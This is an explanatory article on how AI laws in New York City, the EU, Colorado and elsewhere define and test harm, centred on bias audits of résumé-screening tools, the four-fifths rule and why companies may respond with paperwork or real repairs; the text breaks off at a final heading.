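# How AI laws define harm, and how the definitions change what developers do

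## What must a law specify before harm can be tested?

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the businesses and public bodies that use them. New York City has had such a law for hiring software since July 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which covers most sectors, entered into force in August 2024. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had applied. All of these laws aim to prevent some kind of harm, such as software rejecting a qualified applicant because of her sex or a faulty device injuring a patient. Because "harm" is hard to enforce as a legal term, lawmakers have had to operationalize it, that is, turn it into a criterion that someone can check. Their criteria differ widely, and what a company tests, changes or only documents depends a good deal on which one the law uses.

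If a law said only that nobody may use an AI system that causes harm, even a company that wanted to obey would have nothing to test. A résumé-screening tool, for example, scores job applications and passes the best of them to a recruiter. Every applicant it rejects loses something, so on a literal reading the employer would break the law whenever the tool worked. If the law covered only wrongful rejections, someone would have to define what makes a rejection wrongful. A rejected woman cannot know whether the software would have advanced a man with the same record, and neither can the employer until somebody runs the comparison. An inspector who visited before launch would find no harm, because nobody would have applied yet.

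Harm, in the broad sense that these laws share, is a setback to someone's health, safety, property, rights or opportunities. The original text of the EU AI Act has 68 numbered definitions, but none for harm. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of those definitions, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. A developer can estimate the probability by testing, but severity is a judgment, and the definition includes no formula for combining the two. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants in a million and a medical device kills one patient in a million, multiplying probability by severity can show which risk is greater only after someone has decided how many lost jobs weigh as much as a death. The Act comes closest to listing harms in its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health,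 serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

### Five choices

To write a rule that someone can test, lawmakers have to settle:

1. who and what the rule covers;
2. what someone must measure;
3. what level is acceptable;
4. who does the measuring;
5. what follows from a bad result.

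Coverage starts with two roles: the developer, who builds an AI system or model, and the deployer, who uses it on other people, as an employer does when it screens applicants. The EU AI Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has a system built for it and sells it under its own name. People in hiring usually call the developer a "vendor".

Lawmakers must then specify which systems the law covers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's replacement law, covers a system if it processes personal data and its output "materially influences" an important decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law therefore covers a résumé tool that ranks applicants but not one that only summarises their résumés for a recruiter, even though a bad summary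 can keep someone from getting an interview.

An official could test the ranking tool by comparing how often it advances men and women, counting how often it rejects people who would have done the job well, or checking whether its scores predict performance. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a tool that picks names at random will advance men and women at about the same rate, but its picks won't predict who can do the work. Lawmakers can also ignore outcomes and have officials check only whether the company followed a procedure, such as sending applicants a notice.

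New York City's Local Law 144 tests for harm by comparing groups. It covers sex and race or ethnicity but not disability or age, as explained in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the audits that companies published under the law. The city took its categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers count their staff by race and sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since proposed abolishing the form (EEOC, 2026), so the city's measure of harm may lose the federal source of its categories.

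The result of a test also depends on which part of the hiring process is measured. Under federal guidelines from 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), enforcement agencies start with the whole selection process for a job. If the final result shows no marked gap between groups, they usually don't examine each step, so they may miss a résumé screen that favors one group when later interviews even out the numbers. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, an auditor examines the tool by itself.

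Someone must also decide what result is good enough. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish any figure and keep using the tool. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets a standard in words rather than numbers. It bans the sale of systems that foreseeably generate realistic intimate images of real people without consent, unless the developer has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. For the résumé tool, lawmakers might choose between a minimum ratio of women's to men's success rates and a duty to take reasonable care. A number is easy to check and aim for. A phrase like "reasonable care" covers cases that nobody foresaw, but a developer may have to guess what it means until a regulator or court has ruled.

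Who should measure harm depends partly on who holds the data. In hiring, the vendor has the model and the employer has the applicants, but records of the applicants' race and sex are often incomplete. A vendor knows its own product best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside auditor has less at stake but depends on the client for data and usually for fees. Gerchick and colleagues relay a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that yields the most flattering figures. The EU AI Act places some uses, including hiring, in a "high-risk" category with extra duties. For these uses, the measurement is a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, which the developer often carries out itself.

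A bad result can lead to no action, publication, a duty to repair the tool, a fine or a ban on selling it. The consequence depends largely on whether the law applies before harm or imposes liability after it. Conformity assessment lets an authority stop a product before it hurts anyone, but relies on predictions about how people will use it. Liability starts from an actual injury, but the injured person has to discover it and prove the cause, which a rejected applicant can seldom do alone. Colorado's 2026 law combines both approaches. Deployers must notify people before using a covered system, and, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by a US law firm, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination claims based on their relative fault.

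### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Lawmakers' oldest test for harm is the one for discrimination in hiring, and several AI laws borrow from it. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, such as by setting the résumé tool to mark women down. Disparate impact means using a practice that seems neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A tool that deducts points for gaps in employment might disadvantage women, who more often leave work to raise children, even if nobody intended it.

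To detect disparate impact, one begins with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a tool or employer advances. Gerchick and colleagues give a simple case. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

women's impact ratio = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

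The men, as the most selected group, have a ratio of 1.

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for this kind of disadvantage. They generally do not treat a ratio above 0.8 as such evidence. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the law on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools.

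The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths line in both directions. If 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.78, which is below the line, but the difference is not statistically significant by conventional standards and could be due to chance. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the line, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the first difference may not count as adverse impact, and the second may count if it is significant in practice as well as statistically.

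A ratio also doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under the guidelines, using a tool that shows adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates the tool, chiefly with evidence that its scores relate to performance in the job. An employer can therefore have a good defence with a ratio of 0.6 and lack one with a ratio of 0.9. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the agency, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for AI screeners is whether they measure what the job requires.

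In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Mondaq reports that the office would presume common selection procedures lawful, whereas the guidelines require a formal validation study from an employer whose procedure shows adverse impact. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years found disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims compatible, the law firm Husch Blackwell reports. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when National Law Review described the plan. Rescission would remove the agency's rule of thumb and validation procedure, but not the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII itself.

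### Safety work and paperwork

Companies can respond to any of these rules with safety work or paperwork, which may look alike from outside. Safety work is a change to a system, its data or its use that lowers the chance or severity of harm, including a decision not to release the system. Paperwork means documents that a company produces to satisfy a law without making any such change. Suppose an auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women. The vendor does safety work if it traces the ratio to the deduction for employment gaps and removes that deduction. If the employer just posts the ratio on its website and keeps using the system unchanged, it has only done paperwork.

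Paperwork and safety work can be hard to separate, because an engineer may come across the published 0.7 a year later and repair the tool in response. It seems fairest to call the table paperwork and the repair safety work, and to credit the law with the repair only if there is evidence that the table prompted it. Testing is hard to classify for the same reason. A test changes nothing by itself, but a fault has to be found before anyone can repair it.

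Notices may or may not reduce harm. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a deployer has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to tell the person what part the system played and how to use their right to correct wrong data. Most recipients will get a form letter, but someone who uses it to correct an error in their file and get the decision reversed has suffered less harm because of it.

Some real changes to a system or its use don't count as safety work. If a vendor re-engineers its scoring until the ratio reaches 0.8 on the audit sample, with no effect on live applicants, it has improved only the audit result. If an employer drops the tool and goes back to human screeners, that counts as safety work only if the screeners are less biased than the software, which the employer may never have checked.

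### The main laws in December 2026

The EU's 2026 regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the original timetable still applies to most transparency duties and to the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

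In the United States, Colorado's replacement law and California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Colorado's enforcement may be limited at first. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, though the state's draft rules kept the January date. The article also mentions a Connecticut act with duties from October. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), Colorado's attorney general has said only that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Goodwin also points to Illinois, which prohibits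 the use of AI in employment where it results in illegal discrimination.

| Law | Harm targeted | Kind of criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Title VII | Discrimination at work | Outcome, with a defence for job-related practices | In force; EEOC plans to rescind its guidelines |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Race and sex bias in hiring tools | Published measurement, no pass mark | In force since July 2023 |
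| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Requirements to meet before sale | Duties start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Large-scale risks to health, security, rights and society | Transparency, reporting and risk duties | Duties apply |
| EU AI Act: ban on sexual imagery | Non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Prohibition, with a test of adequate safeguards | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
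| Colorado's 2024 act | Algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Adverse decisions that people cannot understand or contest | Notices, data correction, human review | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
| California's ADMT rules | Important decisions that people cannot see into or contest | Notices and consumer rights | Start 1 January 2027 |
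| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Discrimination through AI at work | Outcome | In force |
| Connecticut's 2026 act | Among others, undisclosed use of AI in layoffs | Disclosure | First duties since 1 October 2026 |

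## How can a legal definition change what a developer does?

A company that makes or uses a résumé-screening tool can respond to a new AI law by repairing the tool, publishing a table about it, stopping its use, or arguing that the law doesn't cover it. The wording of the law affects four of the company's decisions: whether to be covered by the law, whether to look for problems, which number to improve, and whether to fix the problems it finds. Most of the theory about these decisions comes from economists and sociologists who studied factories, schools and civil rights law, and it predicts that some well-meant definitions will lead to very little safety work.

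A company can sometimes change whether a law covers it without changing its software. New York City's Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool if, for example, the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, points out that two employers could therefore use identical models and have different duties. An employer near the threshold might avoid the law by giving interviews slightly more weight. Lawmakers can make that harder by tying coverage to facts that outsiders can observe, such as whether a tool ranks applicants, though a broad definition will also cover tools that do little harm.

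### The compliance inequality

Economists who study law enforcement usually start by assuming that a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty it expects for disobeying. If the rule also makes the firm reveal something about itself, the firm complies when:

C + L < p × F

C is the cost of compliance, L is the extra liability the firm expects from its disclosures, p is the chance that the authority detects a violation, and F is the penalty.

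In a hypothetical case, a bias audit would cost an employer $30,000, and its lawyers expect the published results to add $70,000 to the cost of future discrimination claims. The city catches one violator in 20 and fines each one it catches $400,000. Complying would cost the employer $100,000, while not complying has an expected cost of $20,000, so the employer publishes nothing. To change that decision, the city would have to catch more than one violator in four at the current fine, or raise the fine above $2 million at the current detection rate.

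Lawmakers can lower C by specifying a standard method or supplying test data. A pass mark raises C because the company may have to rebuild its tool to meet it. A stricter standard therefore usually needs better detection or a larger fine to make companies comply.

The liability term matters most in disclosure laws. An impact ratio of 0.7 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence under federal law. Lawmakers can reduce L with a safe harbour, a rule that stops others from using published audit results against the company. When *Null Compliance* appeared, no federal body had offered one for audits under local laws. But fear of a lawsuit is also a reason to repair the tool, so it might be better to protect the company only while it fixes the problem rather than permanently.

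The chance of detection, p, depends on what officials and auditors can see. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that nobody can enforce AI rules without the ability to audit. They would give auditors at least "black-box" access, which lets an auditor submit any input and see the output but not the model's inner workings. An auditor could then send the résumé tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Vague rules on coverage reduce p, because an official who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to show that the law required one. Legislators control the fine, F, most directly, but a large fine has little effect when p is close to zero.

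The inequality leaves out some reasons to comply. Cautious firms sometimes follow a rule that may not apply to them, and others publish to look better than their competitors. An engineer may well fix a fault out of embarrassment. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe an approach to regulation that looks at how firms manage themselves and rejects the picture of them as rational "black boxes" calculating the risk of penalties. The inequality is more useful for predicting which way a change in the law will push companies than what any one company will do.

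It also treats compliance as a single choice, whereas a company has to look for a problem before it can decide whether to fix it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, model the two steps separately, with an awkward result. Suppose a firm thinks that a study of its operations has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it. The study has an expected value of $100,000, and the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to make any change that would benefit the public, and that the study also has a 10% chance of revealing one that would cost the firm $2 million:

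0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm now skips the study. A duty to fix known problems can therefore reduce how many problems are known, unless the law also requires firms to look for them. An AI vendor that had to fix any bias it found, but didn't have to test for bias, would have a good reason not to test. *Null Compliance* calls this response "deliberate ignorance".

Requiring firms only to look for problems may be enough when fixing them saves the firm money, as when a factory finds that it is wasting an expensive chemical. Fixing a hiring tool probably saves its vendor money less often, because the people the tool wrongly rejects are not the vendor's customers. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms usually lack sufficient reason either to look for problems or to fix them, so the regulator has to enforce both.

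### The multitask problem

Once a company is testing, it has to decide which results to improve. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

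In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer can attach a bonus only to the measured task. Their formula for the best bonus rate can be written in simplified form as:

bonus rate = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. R grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. When the tasks compete for the same hours, k is positive and the best bonus is smaller. When work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the best bonus is larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus is zero in their model of a building contractor, where the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and the contractor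 can move effort freely between the tasks.

Under an AI law, the penalty or bad publicity takes the place of the bonus. Suppose, in another invented example, that a vendor has 100 hours to reduce wrongful rejections by its résumé tool. If nobody worked on them, sex bias and bias against disabled applicants would each cause 1,000 wrongful rejections a year. Spending h hours on either bias prevents 100 × √h of these rejections, so the first hours prevent the most. The vendor splits its time evenly until a law requires it to test for sex bias and publish the result. It then moves 40 hours from disability bias to sex bias.

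| | Hours on sex bias (tested) | Hours on disability bias (untested) | Rejections from sex bias | Rejections from disability bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 | 50 | 293 | 293 | 586 |
| After, same budget | 90 | 10 | 51 | 684 | 735 |
| After, with 40 extra hours | 90 | 50 | 51 | 293 | 344 |

With a fixed budget, the published figure improves a great deal, but the tool wrongly rejects 149 more people a year. If the vendor adds hours instead of moving them from other work, wrongful rejections fall to 344 a year. If it had done no work on either bias before the law, spending 90 hours on sex bias alone would cut them from 2,000 to 1,051. A narrow test therefore does harm when it displaces useful work that someone was already doing. The contractor result depends on a similar condition, because the contractor in the model does some work without a bonus. Whether a narrow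 legal test is better than none depends partly on how much safety work developers would do without one.

Lawmakers can respond by testing for more kinds of harm, at a higher cost, or by weakening the reward for a good score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could similarly make a separate team, with its own budget, responsible for untested harms. A law could require such a team, though officials would have trouble judging how well it worked.

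### Goodhart's law

A related problem, Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to make decisions. In the multitask example, sex bias did fall, but under Goodhart's law a number can improve while the thing it is meant to measure stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a state test. The students' scores would not have measured how well she taught.

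A hiring tool can produce a misleading number without anyone cheating. Suppose it scores applicants and advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.7. The vendor then lowers the passing score so that 95 men and 88 women advance, which raises the ratio to 0.93. If recruiters still read the ranked list from the top and stop after 85 names, they see the same people as before.

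*Null Compliance* notes that measurements are especially unreliable near a threshold used for decisions, such as the four-fifths line. Officials could make the number harder to manipulate by measuring a later outcome, such as who gets an interview, or by changing the test cases without notice. But a later outcome also reflects the recruiter's choices, and a company finds it harder to prepare for a test that keeps changing.

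### Types of rule

Lawmakers can also avoid setting a number. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or results stage of a company's work.

A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. It works best when officials can measure the result accurately and cheaply, because the company can then find the least expensive way of reaching it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested like any other brake. A general-purpose chatbot, however, has too many uses for a single test to cover. Performance rules tend to fail when officials settle for a number that is easy to collect and companies then concentrate on that number rather than the intended result.

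A technology-based rule requires a company to use a particular method or component. An inspector only has to check that it is there. This kind of rule suits an industry whose firms work in similar ways and whose technology changes slowly. Some AI risks are specific enough for such a rule, and a law could require a chatbot to provide a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. For less specific risks, the required method may not prevent the harm. Coglianese and Crum point out that if a law bans race as an input, a model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes. Such a ban may even keep the developer from noticing the discrimination.

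Management-based rules are for cases where officials can neither measure the result well nor name a method that suits every company. They require a company to look for its own hazards and plan how to control them, and often to carry out the plan and keep records. In food processing, inspectors can't see or smell microbes, laboratory results may arrive after the food has shipped, and plants differ widely. US regulators therefore require each plant to identify the points where it can control contamination and set its own limits there. The EU AI Act similarly requires risks from high-risk systems to be managed throughout a system's life. Because the company writes its own plan, it may treat planning as mere paperwork, or leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to remove.

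Disclosure rules are comparatively easy to pass because nobody has to decide what result is acceptable. Disclosure can work through managers, who may learn something unwelcome about their own product, or through outsiders, who can take their business elsewhere. But outsiders have to find and understand the information, and they need a real alternative. Privacy notices rely on much the same idea, and *Null Compliance* cites research estimating that reading them would take each person hundreds of hours a year. A company with a bad result also has good reason to keep it hard to find.

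Liability has the advantage that a court can hold a developer responsible for a failure that lawmakers didn't foresee. A developer that expects to pay for injuries also has reason to look for the cheapest precaution itself. But liability works poorly when victims can't trace the cause of their harm, and rejected applicants seldom can. Coglianese and Lazer observe that food processors take too few precautions because contamination is hard to trace to one plant.

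Lawmakers can combine these types. For example, the US Department of Agriculture added salmonella limits to its planning rules for meat plants, so that inspectors could check a result as well as a plan.

### Symbolic compliance

The history of US civil rights law is a well-known warning about management duties. Almost every US company has adopted an anti-discrimination policy since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) attributes this partly to the law's breadth and ambiguity. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, Congress banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so organisations had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance.

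Managers often responded with largely symbolic policies, training programmes and personnel manuals, which showed respect for the law but did little to reduce discrimination. Judges then began to treat these policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Companies' own idea of compliance thus became part of the law, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity. Edelman says three conditions contribute to it: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Several AI laws seem to meet all three, with consultants and auditors as the intermediaries.

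The inequality can also explain symbolic compliance. A policy document costs little, and if a court accepts it as proof of reasonable care, it greatly reduces the company's expected penalty. The company then has less reason to pay for a repair.

Coglianese and Crum defend management duties because many AI harms are too varied and poorly defined to measure yet. A duty to search for hazards may then be the only practical option, and it can force companies to define the harms more clearly. They point to the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is speculation, but it is hard to think of a numerical standard lawmakers could have written beforehand that would have caught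 the same fault.

Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may just "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. But an auditor needs some idea of what a good plan looks like, which brings back part of the original difficulty. Inspectors can't apply vague criteria consistently, and very detailed criteria take away the freedom to adapt that justified the approach. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged such strategies unlikely to produce results reliable enough to make them the main form of environmental protection. The case for the approach is strongest for risks that nobody can yet measure, and much weaker for hiring tools, where an auditor with the right data can calculate selection rates in an afternoon.

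### Who can change the system?

Even a good test may not lead to a repair if the law places the duty on a company that can't repair the model. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most employers that use these tools lease them from vendors, which train and maintain the models. The city can regulate local employers but not a software company based elsewhere. According to *Null Compliance*, employers and their auditors usually can't access the model's training data and inner workings. An employer that gets a bad result can change the passing score or drop the tool, but it can't retrain the model.

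Suppose a repair would cost the vendor $200,000, and 100 employers use the tool, each with an expected penalty of $5,000. No single employer would pay for the repair, even though together they expect to lose $500,000. If the vendor faced the full $500,000, it would make the repair. Employers could pressure the vendor by threatening to leave, but they would have to know that the model was at fault and have a better one to switch to.

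Moving every duty to the vendor would create the opposite problem. Employers choose the passing score, the jobs for which they use the tool and how much weight recruiters give its output, and the vendor may not know about these choices. It seems best to give each party the duties that match what it controls, and to say clearly which of them must test, because if both have a general duty to prevent discrimination, each may leave the testing to the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of work inside a firm, it is similarly best to make one person responsible for each task. Colorado's relative-fault rule leaves a court to work out afterwards who could have prevented the harm.

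## What does New York City's bias audit measure?

Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies in New York City from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. The statute (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021) contains little about how to run the test. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, supplied the method in a rule it adopted in April 2023.

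### Which tools the law covers

An AEDT is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion in screening people for a job or a promotion. The law covers only tools that assess people who have applied for a specific position, so it excludes software that searches a bank of résumés and decides whom to invite to apply, even though such software may reject far more people than a screening tool.

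The rule covers a scoring tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024) that this excludes a formula a manager wrote by hand, even if the manager chose the weights in order to discriminate. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Their study of the law draws on public comments and interviews with 17 people who worked with it, most of them auditors.

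A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer does any one of these things:

1. relies on the tool's output alone;
2. gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached from other factors.

Groves and colleagues knew of no hiring system on the market that fully replaced human decisions, so they think whether the law covers a tool depends on what "substantially assist" means.

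Suppose two employers license the same résumé tool and give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives 30% each to a recruiter's rating and a skills test, while the second gives 45% to the recruiter's rating and 15% to the skills test. Only the first employer needs an audit, provided that the second never uses the score to overrule the recruiter. The rule depends on whether the score has more weight than any other single criterion, regardless of how much weight it has overall. A weight of 11% could bring an employer under the law if nine other criteria shared the rest equally, while a weight of 49% would not if an interview counted for 51%.

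Few recruiters work to exact percentages, and one who sees a low score first may judge the whole résumé more harshly. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls the question of whether the law covers a tool "highly fact-specific", because it depends on how an employer weighs and uses each output in practice. Lawyers writing in National Law Review think the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most significant one. An outsider can't determine how much weight an employer gives the output by examining the software.

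### Selection rates

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each of seven race and ethnicity categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two, which the rule calls intersectional categories. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't appear when sex and race are measured separately. For example, if four groups have 100 applicants each and a tool advances 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women, then men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do white and Black applicants. The impact ratios for sex and for race are therefore all 1, but white women and Black men each have an intersectional impact ratio of 0.67.

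Small groups make the intersectional figures unstable. In the department's worked example of 2,571 applicants, women overall have an impact ratio of 0.979. The only intersectional ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advance. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The published summary must still give the reason, the group's number of applicants and its selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves. But a group's percentage of the data is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable. An auditor with a million applicants could leave out a group of 19,000, while in the department's other example, which has 168 applicants, groups of four people are too large to leave out.

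The worked example also contains a mistake. In its race table, 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants advance, giving a ratio of 0.97. In the intersectional table, 172 of 395 advance, which would make the ratio about 0.84. The race table has only 13 more Hispanic applicants than the intersectional table, so it can't have 32 more selections.

It is also unclear whose choices a selection rate measures. The rule's definition includes people "selected to move forward in the hiring process", and its illustration counts women who got an interview "after use of an AEDT". If a recruiter looked at the tool's ranking and then decided for herself whom to interview, the rate includes her choices too. The rule leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it, as Cen and Alur note, so two audits of the same tool may measure different things.

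### Scoring rates and the median

Many tools only give each applicant a score. In its first draft of the rule, from September 2022, the department had auditors compare groups' average scores. The ratio of those averages depends on the scoring scale. If men average 60 and women 40, the ratio is 0.67, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.875 without any change in the ranking.

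The December draft replaced average scores with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score no longer changes the ratio. But the scoring rate counts everyone in the top half, and an employer with hundreds of applications for one job is unlikely to interview that many people.

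Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the employer interviews the 200 people with the highest scores:

| Tool's score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 10% of all applicants | 150 | 50 |
| Above the median but below the top 10% | 350 | 450 |
| Below the median | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the scoring rates are equal and the audit shows an impact ratio of 1. At the cut-off that the employer uses, 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview:

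women's impact ratio = 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33

The published audit shows perfect parity, and a man is three times as likely as a woman to be interviewed.

This can happen whenever one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where both groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50. With standard deviations of 14 and 6 points, the top tenth of all applicants would include about 18% of the more varied group and less than 2% of the other, but the median ratio would still be 1. The more varied group also has more of the lowest scores, so an employer that rejected only the bottom tenth would disadvantage that group instead.

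Filippi and colleagues, who worked at Holistic AI in London, also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and advanced candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers checked whether the ratio at the company's cut-off and the ratio at the median fell on the same side of 0.8, once for gender and once for ethnicity. In four of these 20 comparisons, the ratios fell on different sides. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. The median was therefore a fair guide in most comparisons, but a cut-off in the middle of the scale is a fairly easy test for the median.

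They suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. Using the employer's actual cut-off would be simpler, but a vendor's customers may all have different ones, and a recruiter who reads down a ranked list until the interview slots are full has no fixed cut-off. Using the median at least means that every auditor sets the cut-off the same way. In January 2023, Holistic AI warned the department that scores clustered around two peaks could make the measure misleading, according to the comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The department kept the median in the final rule.

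### Whose applicants are in the data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their records and share one audit. An employer can rely on a shared audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so a hospital and a software firm could share an audit.

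Pooling employers' data produces larger samples but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small one advances 50 of 100 men and only 20 of 100 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.4, but it is allowed to publish the pooled ratio of 0.95.

If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can come from any other source. The department hasn't defined statistical significance or good test data, saying it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop. The summary must explain where the test data came from and why the auditor used it.

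Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from information such as their names. They must instead report how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Some interviewees told Groves and colleagues that guessing went on anyway. One client with no records of gender had assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population. An auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

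The independent auditor does not necessarily run the tests. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a method they have used for Local Law 144 audits at the auditing firm BABL AI. The client tests its own system, and the auditor checks the evidence against a list of criteria. They argue that this keeps auditors from having to judge their own testing. They also think an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, a pass can only mean that somebody tested the tool properly.

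### No result is forbidden

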